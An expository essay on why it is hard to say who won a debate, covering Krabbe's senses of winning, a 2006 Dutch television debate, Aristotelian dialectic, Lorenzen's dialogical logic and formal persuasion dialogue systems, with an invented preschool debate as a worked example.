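# Why It Is Hard to Say Who Won a Debate

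## What people mean when they say someone won a debate

In a debate, people who disagree about a question give reasons for their answers, usually in front of others who will form a view of it. Philosophers have studied debates since Plato and Aristotle. Logicians have built games with exact rules for winning, and AI researchers now have language models argue against each other while a judge picks a side. Most debates between people have no exact rules for winning, but people still declare winners.

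On 3 November 2006, Jan Peter Balkenende, the Christian Democratic prime minister of the Netherlands, debated Wouter Bos, the leader of the Social Democrats, on television. In *Winning and Losing for Arguers*, the Dutch logician Krabbe (2009) collected news reports on the debate. A polling firm questioned 1,342 people, of whom 50 percent named Bos the winner and 46 percent thought Balkenende had come off better. On the Dutch school scale of one to ten, Bos got a 7.2 and Balkenende a 6.9. One broadcaster ran the headline "Bos beats Balkenende in debate", and another ran "Viewers: Bos beats Balkenende in debate". But a jury in the studio chose Balkenende because he made the more confident impression, while Bos seemed stressed to them and kept interrupting.

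The poll was weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. Bos led by four percentage points, but in a simple random sample of that size, the gap between two such shares has a margin of error of about five points. A larger sample would not have removed the disagreement with the jury, because the jury scored the same debate on confidence and did not dispute the poll's count.

### Defeating someone and gaining something

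Krabbe starts from the dictionary, which has two groups of meanings for "win". One is to come out victorious in a battle, contest or race, which he calls the victory sense. The other is to obtain something, whether from a bet or by hard work, which he calls the benefit sense. He expresses the victory sense as "W defeats A in S and thus obtains B", where W is the winner, A the adversary, S the struggle and B whatever is at stake. B might be territory in a war, an acquittal in a lawsuit or the prize in a lottery. In a debate, Krabbe takes B to be "acknowledged superiority", so Bos defeats Balkenende in the television debate and thus obtains the acknowledgement that he was the better man that night.

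Debates differ from wars and lotteries in that last entry. An army can hold a province, and a lottery ticket can have the winning number, whether or not anyone acknowledges it. Acknowledged superiority requires someone to acknowledge it, and the sentence form "X won the debate" doesn't specify who that must be.

Winning a debate can't simply mean being the debater whom the most people consider the winner, because, as Krabbe shows, that definition leads to a regress. A viewer who wants to know who won would have to work out whom people consider the winner. But those people face the same task, so the viewer would have to work out whom people think that people consider the winner, and so on without end. No one would ever have to look at what the debaters said. Polls work in practice because pollsters and viewers use the word "win" differently. The pollster counts how many viewers chose each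 debater, while each viewer applies her own standard, which the percentages don't reveal.

The second broadcaster reported that half the viewers thought Bos was better "in selling his arguments", which a debater can do well even when the arguments are poor. Krabbe concludes that the viewers were judging a performance, in which the quality of the arguments may have counted for something, and that other juries with other standards could judge the same performance differently. On his account, ordinary language has no single notion of winning a debate, because a verdict is always relative to a particular group of evaluators. He contrasts this with winning a lawsuit or a match. The formal games that logicians have devised are like matches in this respect, since they have fixed rules for winning.

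People can still criticize a verdict that is relative to a group. The studio jury gave its reason, so a viewer can reply that Balkenende was not the more confident man, or that a prime minister shouldn't be judged on confidence. A viewer can't make either reply to the 50 percent, because nobody knows what criteria they used.

### Whether anyone should win

Some people think the word "won" doesn't apply to debates at all. Krabbe quotes a contributor to a Dutch web forum who denied that a discussion resembles a contest in any meaningful way. The contributor wrote that a good discussion improves everybody's knowledge, and in that sense there are only "winners".

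The Canadian philosopher Michael Gilbert has a more careful version. In *How to Win an Argument*, he separates creative argument, in which both people are willing to reconsider their positions when they meet strong reasons against them, from attached argument, in which each has an emotional stake in one conclusion winning. He holds that no one really loses a creative argument. Gilbert does not want people to stop arguing. In York University's *York U prof teaches students how to win arguments and influence people* (2005), he describes quarrelling as just one heated style of arguing among many. His only fixed rule for arguing well is to listen, because nobody can persuade a person who already has an opinion without listening to them closely. Josina Makau and Debian Marty go further in *Cooperative Argumentation* (2001), which Krabbe also quotes. They write that a community that deliberates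 together is nearly impossible to achieve where people argue mainly to win.

The philosopher Daniel Cohen puts the complaint as a puzzle, which Boing Boing's *Argument* (2013) reproduces. You believe something and I do not. I raise every objection I can think of, you answer each one to my satisfaction, and I end up agreeing with you. I have gained a belief that has survived a hard test, while you have gained nothing except perhaps some flattery. If arguing is a kind of war, you won, even though only I learned anything. *Winning the Argument?* (2020), a short essay in a collection on the philosophy of Karl Popper, compares debate to trade instead. Theft benefits one side at the other's expense, but trade benefits both, and so can a debate between open-minded people, even if they never agree.

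Krabbe thinks distinguishing his two senses of "winning" resolves most of this dispute. People who call a good discussion "win-win" mean that both sides gained something, while people who say that one side won and the other lost mean that one defeated the other. Both can be true of the same discussion. In Cohen's story, one person defeats the other, but the loser gets most of the benefit. This is odd only if "winning" has to mean both defeating someone and benefiting.

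Geoffrey Goddu, who replied to Krabbe at the same conference, found this too easy. In *Commentary on Erik C. W. Krabbe's "Winning and Losing for Arguers"* (2009), he points out that "Hillary won the debate" can only have the victory sense, because one cannot take a debate home like a medal or a million dollars. A cooperative arguer can say only that she won something *by* debating, such as a better grasp of the other side's view. Goddu then divides the benefit sense in two. A prize goes to the victor and so presupposes a contest. Other gains do not depend on victory, as when a chess player wins the queen but loses the match. The gains that Gilbert cares about are of this second kind, and "gaining" or "learning" would describe them just as well without suggesting a fight. Goddu therefore reads Makau and Marty as rejecting victory itself. On that reading, pointing out that everybody may benefit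 does not answer them.

Goddu is right about the grammar, and Krabbe reworded his conclusion in a reply. But Krabbe also defends victory proper, with an argument that goes back to Aristotle. In the eighth book of the *Topics*, Aristotle describes a debate in which an Answerer picks a thesis and a Questioner tries to refute it by getting him to grant premises from which the opposite follows. Much of Aristotle's advice is competitive. The Questioner should ask for premises out of order, so that the Answerer does not see the conclusion coming, and should now and then raise an objection against himself to quiet suspicion. But Aristotle also requires the Answerer to grant any premise that is more acceptable than the conclusion the Questioner is after, even if it helps to refute his own thesis. Aristotle says that the two have a common task, and at least part of that task is to produce a good argument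 together. The scholar Marta Wlodarczyk, whom Krabbe quotes, infers that a desire to win would do no harm as long as it stays subordinate to the common task, and might even drive each side to try to perform the task better than the other.

Krabbe adds an argument from realism in his longer chapter for Ribeiro's *Rhetoric and Argumentation in the Beginning of the XXIst Century* (2009). People who start arguing already disagree, are attached to their positions, are prone to fallacies, and want to win. Rules designed for people without these traits would give no useful guidance to the people who need it. In 1982, he and the philosopher Else Barth had included a modest reward for winning in their own rules of discussion. The loser must say that the other side has won by rational means, and the winner may announce the loser's defeat only by adding that the loser also argued rationally throughout.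 Krabbe suspects that without the prospect of some such reward, many people would not bother to settle their differences by discussion.

This answers Makau and Marty only if the desire to win stays in second place. Krabbe (2008) acknowledges in his farewell lecture, *Being Right, Admitting that Someone is Right, Being Judged Right*, that it can easily come first. Arguers then start to see admitting that the other person is right as a bad move, even where it is the reasonable one, and they slide into fallacies. He gives no evidence on how often people keep the two aims in order, and this would surely vary with the setting. Goddu doubts that one model fits every case. Courts, for example, may need adversaries even if scientific inquiry does better without them.

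A judge still has to decide who defeated whom, which is what people want to know when they ask "Who won?" after a debate. The reply "they both learned a great deal" may be true and important, but it doesn't answer that question.

### Three questions behind one verdict

Even a judge who uses "won" only in the sense of victory may be deciding whether the claim under debate is true, who argued better, or which debater the audience moved towards.

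In *Arguments with Losers* (2016), the philosopher Andrew Aberdein treats a debate as won when the audience is convinced, whether or not the winner is right. He distinguishes real winners, who win and are right, from mere winners, who win and are wrong. He divides losers the same way, and counts Aristarchus as a mere loser, one who loses but is right. Aristarchus held in antiquity that the earth goes round the sun, but he had little evidence for it, and Ptolemy's opposing view prevailed. A judge who asked which side had the better evidence at the time would have sided with Ptolemy, and that judgment would also have been correct.

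Someone can also be right and win a debate without the win being evidence that they are right. Aberdein describes arguers who are in the right but win only because their opponents argue badly or the audience is incompetent. This problem does not arise in chess, where there is no fact about who deserved to win apart from the result. Anyone who treats a debate like a chess match therefore ignores whether the claim is true.

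Asking who argued better means asking how well the debaters used the material they had. Krabbe remarks in his lecture that someone who is right may offer such weak arguments that nobody could reasonably be expected to agree. A judge can think a claim is true, perhaps for reasons nobody raised in the debate, and still think its defender argued worse. But "better" may refer to the strength of the reasons, the replies each side gave, or the delivery. The Dutch studio jury appears to have judged mainly by delivery.

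Movement in the audience means a change in its opinions during the debate, and some public debates measure it by taking a vote before and after. The Dutch poll mainly asked who had won, and a lifelong Christian Democrat could answer Bos and still vote for Balkenende. The reports contain one figure on movement. Of the people who had intended to vote for the Socialist Party before the debate, 19 percent said afterwards that they would vote for Bos's party. Bos seems to have gained these voters from a third party, so the figure does not show that he took any from Balkenende, his opponent in the debate.

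So "Bos won" might be a true answer to one of these questions and a false answer to another. Two people who disagree about whether Bos won may be answering different questions and agree about the debate itself.

### A short debate to judge

Judging a debate in detail requires a few terms. A claim is a statement that a speaker puts forward for others to accept. A premise is a statement that the speaker offers as a reason for the claim. An argument is the claim together with its premises. In everyday English, "an argument" can also mean the whole exchange, which is how Aberdein uses it. The proponent defends the claim under debate, and the opponent challenges it. The judge is the person, panel or language model that gives the verdict.

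Krabbe also describes a pure opponent, who disputes the proponent's claim without taking a position of her own. The proponent wins when the other side concedes the claim, and the pure opponent wins when the proponent withdraws it. In most debates neither happens, so a judge has to decide who won.

The following exchange and the studies in it are invented. Ana and Ben have a fixed amount of time to debate whether their city should subsidise preschool.

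| Move | Speaker | What the speaker puts forward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | The city should subsidise preschool, because children who attend do better at school. |
| B | Ben | The study behind that followed only families who chose to enrol. |
| C | Ana | A second study, which gave places by lottery, found the same gain. |
| D | Ben | In that study the gain had faded by age ten. |
| E | Ben | The money would do more good in primary schools. |
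| F | Ana | Even if scores fade, parents can go out to work. |

Ana, the proponent, claims that the city should subsidise preschool. Her premise in move A is that children who attend do better at school. In move B, Ben raises a common objection to studies of this kind, which is that parents who enrol a child may have more money or take more interest in schooling, so their children might have done better even without preschool. A lottery addresses this objection because chance decides which children get a place. In move D, Ben turns from whether the gain is real to how long it lasts.

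Up to that point Ben has acted as a pure opponent. In move E he makes a claim of his own, that primary schools would be a better use of the money, but gives no premise for it. In her last move, Ana gives a new reason for the subsidy that does not depend on test scores. When time runs out, she has not addressed the claim about primary schools, although she had a turn to do so. Ben has not replied to her point about working parents, but he had no turn left.

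## How formal dialogue games decide a winner

A dialogue game is a set of rules that determine who may say what and when, and in many games also who wins. If the rules are complete, two people who apply them to the same transcript will name the same winner, even if one of them found the loser more impressive.

### Aristotle's questioner and answerer

Aristotle's debates between a Questioner and an Answerer come close to being such a game. According to ICAR's *Dialectic*, a reference article from a French research laboratory, the Questioner may ask only yes-or-no questions. The Questioner wins if he gets the Answerer to contradict the Answerer's own thesis, and otherwise the Answerer wins.

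Suppose the Answerer holds that virtue is teachable. The Questioner asks whether everything teachable has teachers, and the Answerer says yes. The Questioner then asks whether virtue has teachers, and the Answerer says no. These answers imply that virtue is not teachable, which contradicts the Answerer's claim, so the Questioner wins. In *Antilogic*, Castelnérac and Marion (2013) describe the Answerer's admissions as a scoreboard from which the Questioner tries to derive an impossibility.

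An Answerer can lose and still have answered well. In the *Topics*, Aristotle says the Questioner's job is to draw out the most extravagant paradoxes that follow from the Answerer's position, while the Answerer's is to make them appear to be the fault of the position rather than his own.

Krabbe points out that Aristotle never lists the rules, because his audience already knew the practice, so modern scholars have had to reconstruct them. Aristotle complains about "peevish" Answerers who refuse premises they ought to grant, but the reconstructed rules don't appoint anyone to decide which premises those are. An Answerer who denied that everything teachable has teachers would escape refutation, and spectators could disagree about whether he was being careful or peevish.

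Medieval logicians held similar debates called *obligationes*. The two disputants agreed on a statement, typically a false one. One then had to answer questions as if it were true, without contradicting himself unnecessarily, while the other tried to force him into a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* does not count these debates as logical games in the modern sense, because the textbooks derived their rules from principles of sound reasoning and a teacher could always discover new ones. Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who has studied the debates, argues that they resemble modern systems much more closely. If the rules were open-ended, a loser could dispute a defeat by appealing to a rule that nobody had stated before the debate.

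### Attacks and defences in dialogical logic

In 1958 the German mathematician and philosopher Paul Lorenzen proposed a game with exact rules in a lecture called *Logik und Agon* ("Logic and Contest"). He and Kuno Lorenz developed it into dialogical logic. Neither the proponent nor the opponent needs to know any facts, because the game tests only whether the proponent's claim holds because of its logical form, as "if it is raining and cold, then it is raining" does.

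Lorenzen explained words such as "and" and "or" by what a person who uses them must be ready to defend. The rules below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022). A and B stand for any statements, and the same rules apply to both players.

| One player asserts | The other attacks by | The first player defends by |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | choosing A or B and asking for it | asserting the one the attacker chose |
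| A or B | asking which one | asserting A or asserting B, as the defender prefers |
| If A, then B | asserting A | asserting B |
| Not A | asserting A | (no defence) |

If a player says that it is raining and cold, the attacker chooses which half the player must defend, because both have to hold. If the player says that it is raining or cold, the defender chooses, because one is enough. Similarly, the attacker picks the example for "every", and the defender picks it for "some". A player attacks "if A, then B" by asserting A, and the other player defends it by asserting B. A player also attacks "not A" by asserting A. There is no defence against this attack, but the player who said "not A" may be able to attack A in turn.

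Dialogical logic has further rules, not given in the table, for whose turn it is and when the game ends. The proponent moves first by stating the claim, and the players then take turns. Every later move must be an attack or a defence from the table. A player may answer only the latest attack that is still open, and may answer it only once. Before the first attack, each player chooses a limit on how many times they may attack the same statement. In the plays below, both players have chosen a limit of one.

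Unlike the opponent, the proponent may assert an atomic statement (one that contains no logical words, such as "it is raining") only if the other player has already asserted it. Without this rule, he could defend "if it is cold, then it is raining" simply by asserting that it is raining. The rule prevents him from winning by introducing a fact that the opponent might dispute.

Finally, a player who has no move left on their turn loses, and the other player wins. No jury is needed, because anyone can check from the rules whether a player has a move.

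### Two claims played out

Let *p* stand for "it is raining" and *q* for "it is cold". The proponent claims that if *p* and *q*, then *p*.

| Move | Player | What the player does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proponent | asserts "if *p* and *q*, then *p*" | states the claim |
| 1 | Opponent | asserts "*p* and *q*" | attacks move 0 |
| 2 | Proponent | asks for the first half | attacks move 1 |
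| 3 | Opponent | asserts *p* | defends against move 2 |
| 4 | Proponent | asserts *p* | defends against move 1 |

After move 1, the proponent has to assert the "then" part of his claim, which is *p*. He can't do so yet, because the opponent has asserted only "*p* and *q*", not *p* by itself. So he attacks her statement by asking for its first half. She has to assert *p*, and he repeats it. The proponent wins because she now has no move. The table contains no attack on an atomic statement, and she has already used her one attack on the original claim.

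In *Logical Semantics, Dialogical Argumentation, and Textual Entailment*, Catta, Moot and Retoré (2020) describe a proponent's win in a formal dialogue game as having the last word. The proponent ends on a statement that the opponent cannot attack without breaking the rules.

Now suppose that the proponent claims that if *p* or *q*, then *p*. This is false on a cold, dry day.

| Move | Player | What the player does | Purpose |
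|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proponent | asserts "if *p* or *q*, then *p*" | states the claim |
| 1 | Opponent | asserts "*p* or *q*" | attacks move 0 |
| 2 | Proponent | asks which one | attacks move 1 |
| 3 | Opponent | asserts *q* | defends against move 2 |

The proponent again needs to assert *p*, but the opponent has asserted only *q*. The proponent can't attack *q*, because it is atomic, and he has already used his one attack on "*p* or *q*". He has no move left, so he loses.

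The proponent might want to ask "which one?" again, hoping for a different answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* presents a version of the game in which he may repeat an attack as often as he likes. Under those rules, he could keep asking and the opponent could keep answering *q*, so the play would never end and he would never win. The limit on repeated attacks rules out such plays. It rarely prevents a player from winning, because an opponent who can answer an attack once can usually answer it again in the same way.

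### Winning once and being able to win every time

In the second play, the opponent could have answered *p* at move 3. The proponent would then have repeated *p* and won because she chose badly, although his claim would have been no better than before.

A player can also lose with a valid claim by defending the wrong part of it. Suppose the proponent claims "either *p* and *q*, or if *p* then *p*". The opponent asks which one he will defend, and he picks "*p* and *q*". She then asks for *p*, which he may not assert because she has not asserted it, so he loses. Had he picked "if *p* then *p*", she would have had to attack it by asserting *p*, and he could have repeated *p* and won.

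Logicians therefore distinguish winning a play from having a winning strategy, which is a plan that wins whatever the other player does. In the game about "if *p* and *q*, then *p*", the opponent never had a real choice, because her only attack was to assert "*p* and *q*" and her only defence was to assert *p*. The proponent's moves in that play so amount to a winning strategy. In the game about "if *p* or *q*, then *p*", the opponent has the winning strategy, which is to answer *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that exactly one player has a winning strategy in every game of this kind.

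A claim is logically valid if it holds whether its atomic statements are true or false. Winning one play can't establish this, because the opponent may not have made the moves that expose a flaw. "If it is raining or cold, then it is raining" fails only when it is cold and dry, and the opponent raises that case only if she answers "it is cold" when asked which is true. Dialogical logic therefore counts a claim as valid when the proponent has a winning strategy for it, which is a way to win however the opponent responds.

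There is also a more technical reason why winning one play can't be the same as validity. Every play ends, so a computer can always work out who won. But no program can work out, for every claim that uses "every" and "some", whether the claim is valid. If winning a play were the same as validity, a program that checks who won could do this.

In 1985, 27 years after Lorenzen's lecture, Walter Felscher published the first correct proof that the game matches intuitionistic logic, as Lorenzen wanted. The proponent has a winning strategy for a claim exactly when the claim is provable in that logic. An intuitionistic proof of "A or B" has to include a proof of A or a proof of B. Classical logic doesn't require this, because it treats every statement as either true or false, even when nobody can prove which.

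The two logics give different winners for "*p* or not *p*", which shows how much the result can depend on the rules of procedure. The proponent states the claim, and the opponent asks which half he will defend. He can't assert *p* until she has, so he asserts "not *p*". She attacks by asserting *p*. He has no defence against that attack, and the rules so far don't let him answer her first question again, so he loses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rules for classical logic do let him answer that question again. He can now answer *p*, since she has just asserted it, and he wins.

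Both games use the same table of attacks and defences, so the players agree on what "or" and "not" mean. They also make the same moves until one set of rules stops the proponent and the other lets him continue. Similarly, two judges who agreed about everything the debaters said could still disagree about the winner if they had different views about whether a debater may return to an earlier question. The logician Wilfrid Hodges objects that Lorenzen never explained what a player achieves by winning, but once the players have fixed the rules, the winner is not in doubt.

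### Games about what people actually disagree on

Ana and Ben's debate about preschool depends on a factual question, whether children who attend do better at school. Logical form cannot settle that question, and dialogical logic has no move for offering a study as evidence. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to build games for disagreements like this, and not all of their games have a winner.

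Else Barth and Krabbe stayed close to Lorenzen. Their 1982 rules require the loser to acknowledge the winner and specify when. They divide a discussion into chains of arguments, each a series of connected moves that begins with an attack on the proponent's claim and in which nobody takes back or replaces a move. Under rule FD W1, a party that has lost or exhausted its rights in a chain must acknowledge that the other side has won that chain. FD W2 governs the winner's announcement for each chain in the same way.

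A discussion usually contains several chains, and Barth and Krabbe have matching rules for the discussion as a whole. A player who withdraws a bad move and tries something else begins a new chain, so one failed line of argument need not decide the discussion. The loser announces the result by conceding. The rules determine whether a player has any rights left, and a player who has none must concede even if he still thinks he is right.

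The Dutch computer scientist Henry Prakken compared the main games of this kind in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006). The paper covers dialogues in which people try to resolve a difference of opinion by persuading each other. A system for such dialogues needs a list of possible moves and a protocol, which determines the legal moves at each point, whose turn it is and when the dialogue is over. It also needs rules for how each move changes the players' commitments, and outcome rules that identify the winner and the loser. It does not include advice on how to play well.

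A commitment is a statement that a party has accepted in the dialogue and can be held to. The party need not believe it. In Prakken's example, a defendant maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. He is publicly committed to the claim that he is innocent, and the other side can argue against that claim without knowing what he believes.

Most of the systems Prakken reviews use some version of the following moves.

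| Move | Typical replies |
|---|---|
| Claim something | ask why, claim the opposite, or concede |
| Ask why | give a reason, or retract the claim |
| Give a reason | ask why a premise is true, or concede a premise |
| Ask for the other side's opinion | claim it, claim the opposite, or decline to commit |
| Concede or retract | (none) |

Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's commitments, and retracting it takes it away. Asking why adds nothing. Giving a reason commits the speaker to the premises.

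Prakken illustrates these moves with a dialogue in which Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and Paul says it has an airbag. Olga concedes the airbag but claims the car is not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers reported this but replies that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga then gives a different reason, the car's very high maximum speed. Paul says he was wrong to call his car safe.

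In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, only a concession or a retraction decides the winner. Olga has won under these rules because Paul retracted his claim. But she has won little, because Paul is no longer committed to the car being safe but has not accepted that it is unsafe. He also still holds that newspapers are unreliable, a point Olga never answered. She didn't need to, because her argument about speed was enough to make him retract his claim.

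Prakken contrasts pure persuasion with conflict resolution, in which the players' commitments do not fully determine the result. In a criminal trial, for instance, a court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end. Debates in which neither side gives in resemble a trial in this respect. Prakken's definition allows a third party to decide the result but does not specify the standard that party should apply.

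### Commitments without a winner

Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* (1970) helped start the modern study of these games, designed systems that record each speaker's commitments but have no rules for winning or losing. Krabbe regrets this for the sake of logic, because a game without winners has no winning strategies, and without winning strategies it can't define validity. He adds that Hamblin's systems are still useful for studying other aspects of argument.

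Jim Mackenzie published a system in 1979 that was meant to prevent circular arguments, and it does this well enough without a winner. If one player claims *p*, the other asks why, the first offers *q* as the reason and the other asks why again, the first player may not go back to *p*. But Prakken points out that Mackenzie also left open when a dialogue ends and put few limits on what players may bring up. One player can claim *p*, the other can claim *q*, the first can ask about *r*, the other can deny *r*, and the first can retract *s*. All these moves are legal even if *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* are unrelated.

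The permissive persuasion dialogue that Douglas Walton and Krabbe published in 1995 is much stricter. Each player starts with a list of assertions and a list of concessions. Players have to defend their assertions if the other side asks, but not their concessions. In each turn, a player has to respond to everything in the other side's last turn except the concessions. The dialogue ends after a number of turns fixed in advance, and the rules for pure persuasion then decide who has won.

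Prakken works through an example, with players called White and Black, in which this leads to no result. White asserts *a*. Black conceded *f* before the dialogue began, and he has used *j* as a premise in one of his arguments. White now argues that *f* and *j* together imply *a*, and Black concedes that they do. Because Black's commitments now imply the claim he disputes, the rules require him either to concede *a*, which would give White the win on that point, or to withdraw one of the commitments that imply it, and he withdraws *f*.

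The record of commitments has worked as intended, since Black has had to give up something he had accepted. But if the dialogue stops here, White still asserts *a* and Black still disputes it. White also still disputes Black's main assertion, so nobody has won on either. Walton and Krabbe's system has exact rules for moves, replies, commitments and stopping, yet a dialogue can still end without a winner. Fixing the number of turns guarantees that the dialogue will end, but not that either player will have given in by then. Lorenzen's game avoids this problem because a play ends when a player has no move left, and that player loses.

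### Four conditions for a definite winner

These systems suggest that for every debate to have a definite winner, a game needs a closed list of moves, a fixed set of replies to each move, a record of what each side has accepted, and a stopping rule that also determines who has lost. The preschool exchange has none of these.

In dialogical logic, only the attacks and defences in the table count as moves, whereas Ana and Ben can say whatever they like. In move B, Ben questions whether the study shows that preschool caused the gain, without denying that children who attend preschool do better or asking Ana for another reason. Prakken found that Walton and Krabbe's system has no place for an objection of this type, such as Paul's reply that newspapers are unreliable. In that system, a player can only challenge the unstated premise that connects the reason to the conclusion. A short list of moves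 can therefore exclude good objections. Computer scientists who model debates as networks of attacks between arguments do allow for these objections, but they also have to decide which remarks count as attacks.

Formal dialogue games have a fixed set of replies. If someone attacks "A and B" by asking for A, the only defence is to assert A, and everyone can see whether the defender has done so. Ana's reply to Ben's objection, a second study, is harder to classify. One judge could treat it as a defence of her original premise, since the new study found the same gain. Another could say that she has given up on the first study and replaced it. Barth and Krabbe's rules would then put the second study in a new chain, and the judge would still have to decide whether Ana had lost the old one. Move E, Ben's claim that the money would do more good in primary schools, is harder still, because it might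 be an objection to the subsidy or a separate proposal, and the two would call for different replies. Prakken has a rule for naming the current winner at any point in a dialogue, but it works only if each reply has a definite target.

**A record of commitments.** In her last move, Ana says, "Even if scores fade, parents can go out to work." She may be accepting that the gain fades, in which case Ben can hold her to it later, or she may be granting it only for the sake of argument. The exchange has no rule for deciding which she has done.

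Ana's silence about primary schools raises a similar problem. Under the usual rules in Prakken's review, Ben's claim commits only Ben. Under Mackenzie's rules, silence counts as consent, so a claim also commits the person who hears it until they challenge it. Ana had a turn after move E and didn't challenge it, so under Mackenzie's rules she has accepted that the money would do more good in primary schools, which would badly damage her case for the subsidy. Both rules are clear and workable, but Ana and Ben adopted neither, so a judge who applies one afterwards is adding a rule the debaters didn't know about.

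**A game needs a stopping rule to determine who has lost.** Plays in dialogical logic can end because the players take compound statements apart until they reach atomic ones, which nobody can attack. Ordinary claims don't break down into statements that are immune to attack. Ben could ask Ana why a lottery makes a study more reliable, then ask why her answer is true, and so on for as long as he liked. Prakken notes that players in his own system can avoid losing by endlessly challenging premises. He mentions two remedies. The players can agree beforehand on facts that nobody may dispute, or a third party can step in and require the challenger to argue against the premise. The second remedy brings back a judge, who has to decide when the challenges have become unreasonable.

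Ana and Ben stop because they run out of time, which doesn't determine who lost. Ana still supports the subsidy and Ben has not conceded it, so under the rules for pure persuasion nobody has won. Ana has the last word. In Lorenzen's game that would mean Ben had no legal reply, but here he has only run out of time.

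## Whether winning a formal game tells us anything about real debates

In Lorenzen's game, the proponent of "if it is raining and cold, then it is raining" wins because the opponent runs out of legal moves. We can agree that he won and still wonder what he achieved. If his win corresponds to nothing outside the game, judges of real debates can learn little from it.

### The Dawkins question

Logicians sometimes say that games explain logical notions better than other definitions do because a player is motivated to win. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges replies that this motive explains nothing until we know what the player achieves by winning. He asks for a realistic situation in which someone is trying to do something intelligible, and doing it is the same as winning the game. He calls this demand the Dawkins question, after the biologist Richard Dawkins. Biologists who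 use games to model evolution write as if some actor were pursuing a purpose, and Dawkins asked who or what that actor was.

In some formal games, winning means achieving what the player is trying to do. *Four paradigms for logical games* (Hodges, 2010) describes one that compares two mathematical structures, such as the whole numbers from zero upwards and all the numbers on a continuous line. A player called Spoiler picks a number from either structure, and Duplicator tries to pick one from the other so that the order of the picks matches. She wins if she can match every pick. Suppose Spoiler picks 0 from the whole numbers, Duplicator picks 5 from the line, and Spoiler then picks 4 from the line. Duplicator loses because she needs a whole number below 0, and there isn't one. Hodges warns against saying that she is trying to prove the structures alike, since a proof would take a winning strategy.

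The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka designed games that test whether a statement is true. In the game for "for every whole number, there is a larger odd number", one player picks a number, say 10, and the other answers with 11. The first player can dispute that 11 is larger than 10, or try to show that 11 is even by naming a number that is half of it, but loses either way. The statement is true exactly when the second player has a winning strategy. In this example, she can always win by adding one to an even number or two to an odd number.

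Hintikka raised the Dawkins question himself in lectures published in 1973, and answered that the games represent seeking and finding. The second player, called Myself, is looking for an object of a certain kind. The first player is a hostile Nature, who can never be relied on to present such an object, so Myself needs a winning strategy to be sure of finding one.

Hodges finds this unconvincing for two reasons. Nature's motives are irrelevant, since adding one or two works just as well if the first number comes up by chance. And nothing in the game corresponds to seeking, because the second player names 11 without any step in the rules where she searches for it. Hodges suggests that it may be more helpful to think of her winning strategy as a kind of proof that the statement is true. That seems right, but a proof doesn't need an opponent, so the contest would add little to the explanation.

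### Hodges against Lorenzen

Lorenzen said more than Hintikka about attack and defence, and he claimed that his games justified the logic they produced. Hodges and Krabbe debated that claim in a 2001 symposium called *Dialogue Foundations*. Hodges concluded that games give logicians helpful metaphors and representations, but no real analysis of logical concepts. He also concluded that some standard explanations in terms of competitive games don't work.

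Hodges's main complaint is that many of Lorenzen's "attacks" help the player under attack. He compares an opponent who attacks "A and B" to an examiner who asks a student to prove only one half of a two-part statement, when the student would otherwise have had to prove both. Suppose Ana had claimed that preschool improves school results and also lets parents work. If only one attack were allowed, an opponent in Lorenzen's game would have to choose one half, but Ben would want to attack both.

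Hodges makes a similar point about "if A, then B", which the opponent attacks by asserting A. The standard way to prove such a claim is to assume A and derive B, so the proponent would have introduced A anyway. Having two players also doesn't separate assumptions, made by the opponent, from claims, made by the proponent, because the proponent asserts A too when he attacks an "if A, then B" that the opponent has put forward.

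When the proponent wins a play under these rules, he has produced part of a proof, and the opponent's choices determine which part. Hodges sees no sensible reason why anyone would take the opponent's role. He also thinks that some of the rules exist only to give the proponent a winning strategy for the right claims. If so, Lorenzen started from a system of proof and presented it as a debate.

Hodges also thinks Lorenzen left out an attack that real debaters use. A person can argue that a claim is false, or that it is useless for further deductions even if it is true. Ben's move D is close to the second kind, since a real gain supports the subsidy less if it fades.

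### Krabbe's reply

In his half of the symposium, *Dialogue Logic Restituted*, Krabbe answers with a situation in which people might want to play by Lorenzen's rules. He calls it immanent criticism, which means beating someone on their own terms. For example, Abelard believes in an omnipotent God. Eloise claims, without defending a rival view, that if God is omnipotent, he can create a stone that he cannot lift. Abelard rejects this, and Eloise has to show that he can't reject it and keep his other beliefs.

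Abelard challenges Eloise by granting, for the sake of argument, that God is omnipotent. He has already conceded that if God can perform any action, God can create any object. Eloise asks him to grant that God can perform any action. If he does, he must also accept that God can create any object, and she can use that to argue for the stone. If he doesn't, they argue about that step instead. Eloise wins when Abelard can no longer refuse to agree without giving up something he has accepted.

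Eloise is trying to show Abelard that his position commits him to something he would rather deny, and Abelard is trying to keep his position without accepting it. This is a good answer to the Dawkins question because both aims make sense outside logic. It also makes Abelard's odd behaviour as the opponent easier to understand. If Eloise claims two things and he doubts only one, he will ask about that one, and she may skip what he takes for granted.

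Krabbe agrees that the word "attack" is inappropriate and prefers "challenge". An opponent helps the proponent only when the rules leave him no less helpful option, as happens in many competitive games. The opponent may also be saving the other half of an "and" claim for a later chain of arguments. As for the missing attack, Krabbe says that Lorenzen's opponent doesn't argue that a claim is false either. He doesn't argue at all, because only the proponent has anything to defend. Krabbe adds that when the proponent argues indirectly, through one of the opponent's concessions, the opponent can grant the intermediate step and make her show that it leads to her claim.

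Krabbe does concede that in many games of Lorenzen's type, nobody can introduce new material once play has begun. Hodges had taken examples from Strindberg's play *Miss Julie*, in which Julie thinks the people love her and the servant Jean contradicts her with a remark about their spitting. Krabbe had already proposed letting the proponent defend a claim with any sentence she likes, which the opponent must then either challenge or concede. This change doesn't affect which claims have a winning strategy, but it allows new material such as Jean's remark.

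Krabbe distinguishes several strengths of winning. The weakest is to win a single chain of arguments. A stronger one is to win every chain the opponent actually raises, until the opponent can think of no more. A strategy that would beat any opponent who had made the same concessions is stronger still, and the strongest is one that would work whatever the opponent conceded. Krabbe thinks the second is enough to win a discussion by rational means, even though it isn't a proof. The mistake is to exaggerate, for instance by claiming to have proved something after only meeting this particular opponent's criticism.

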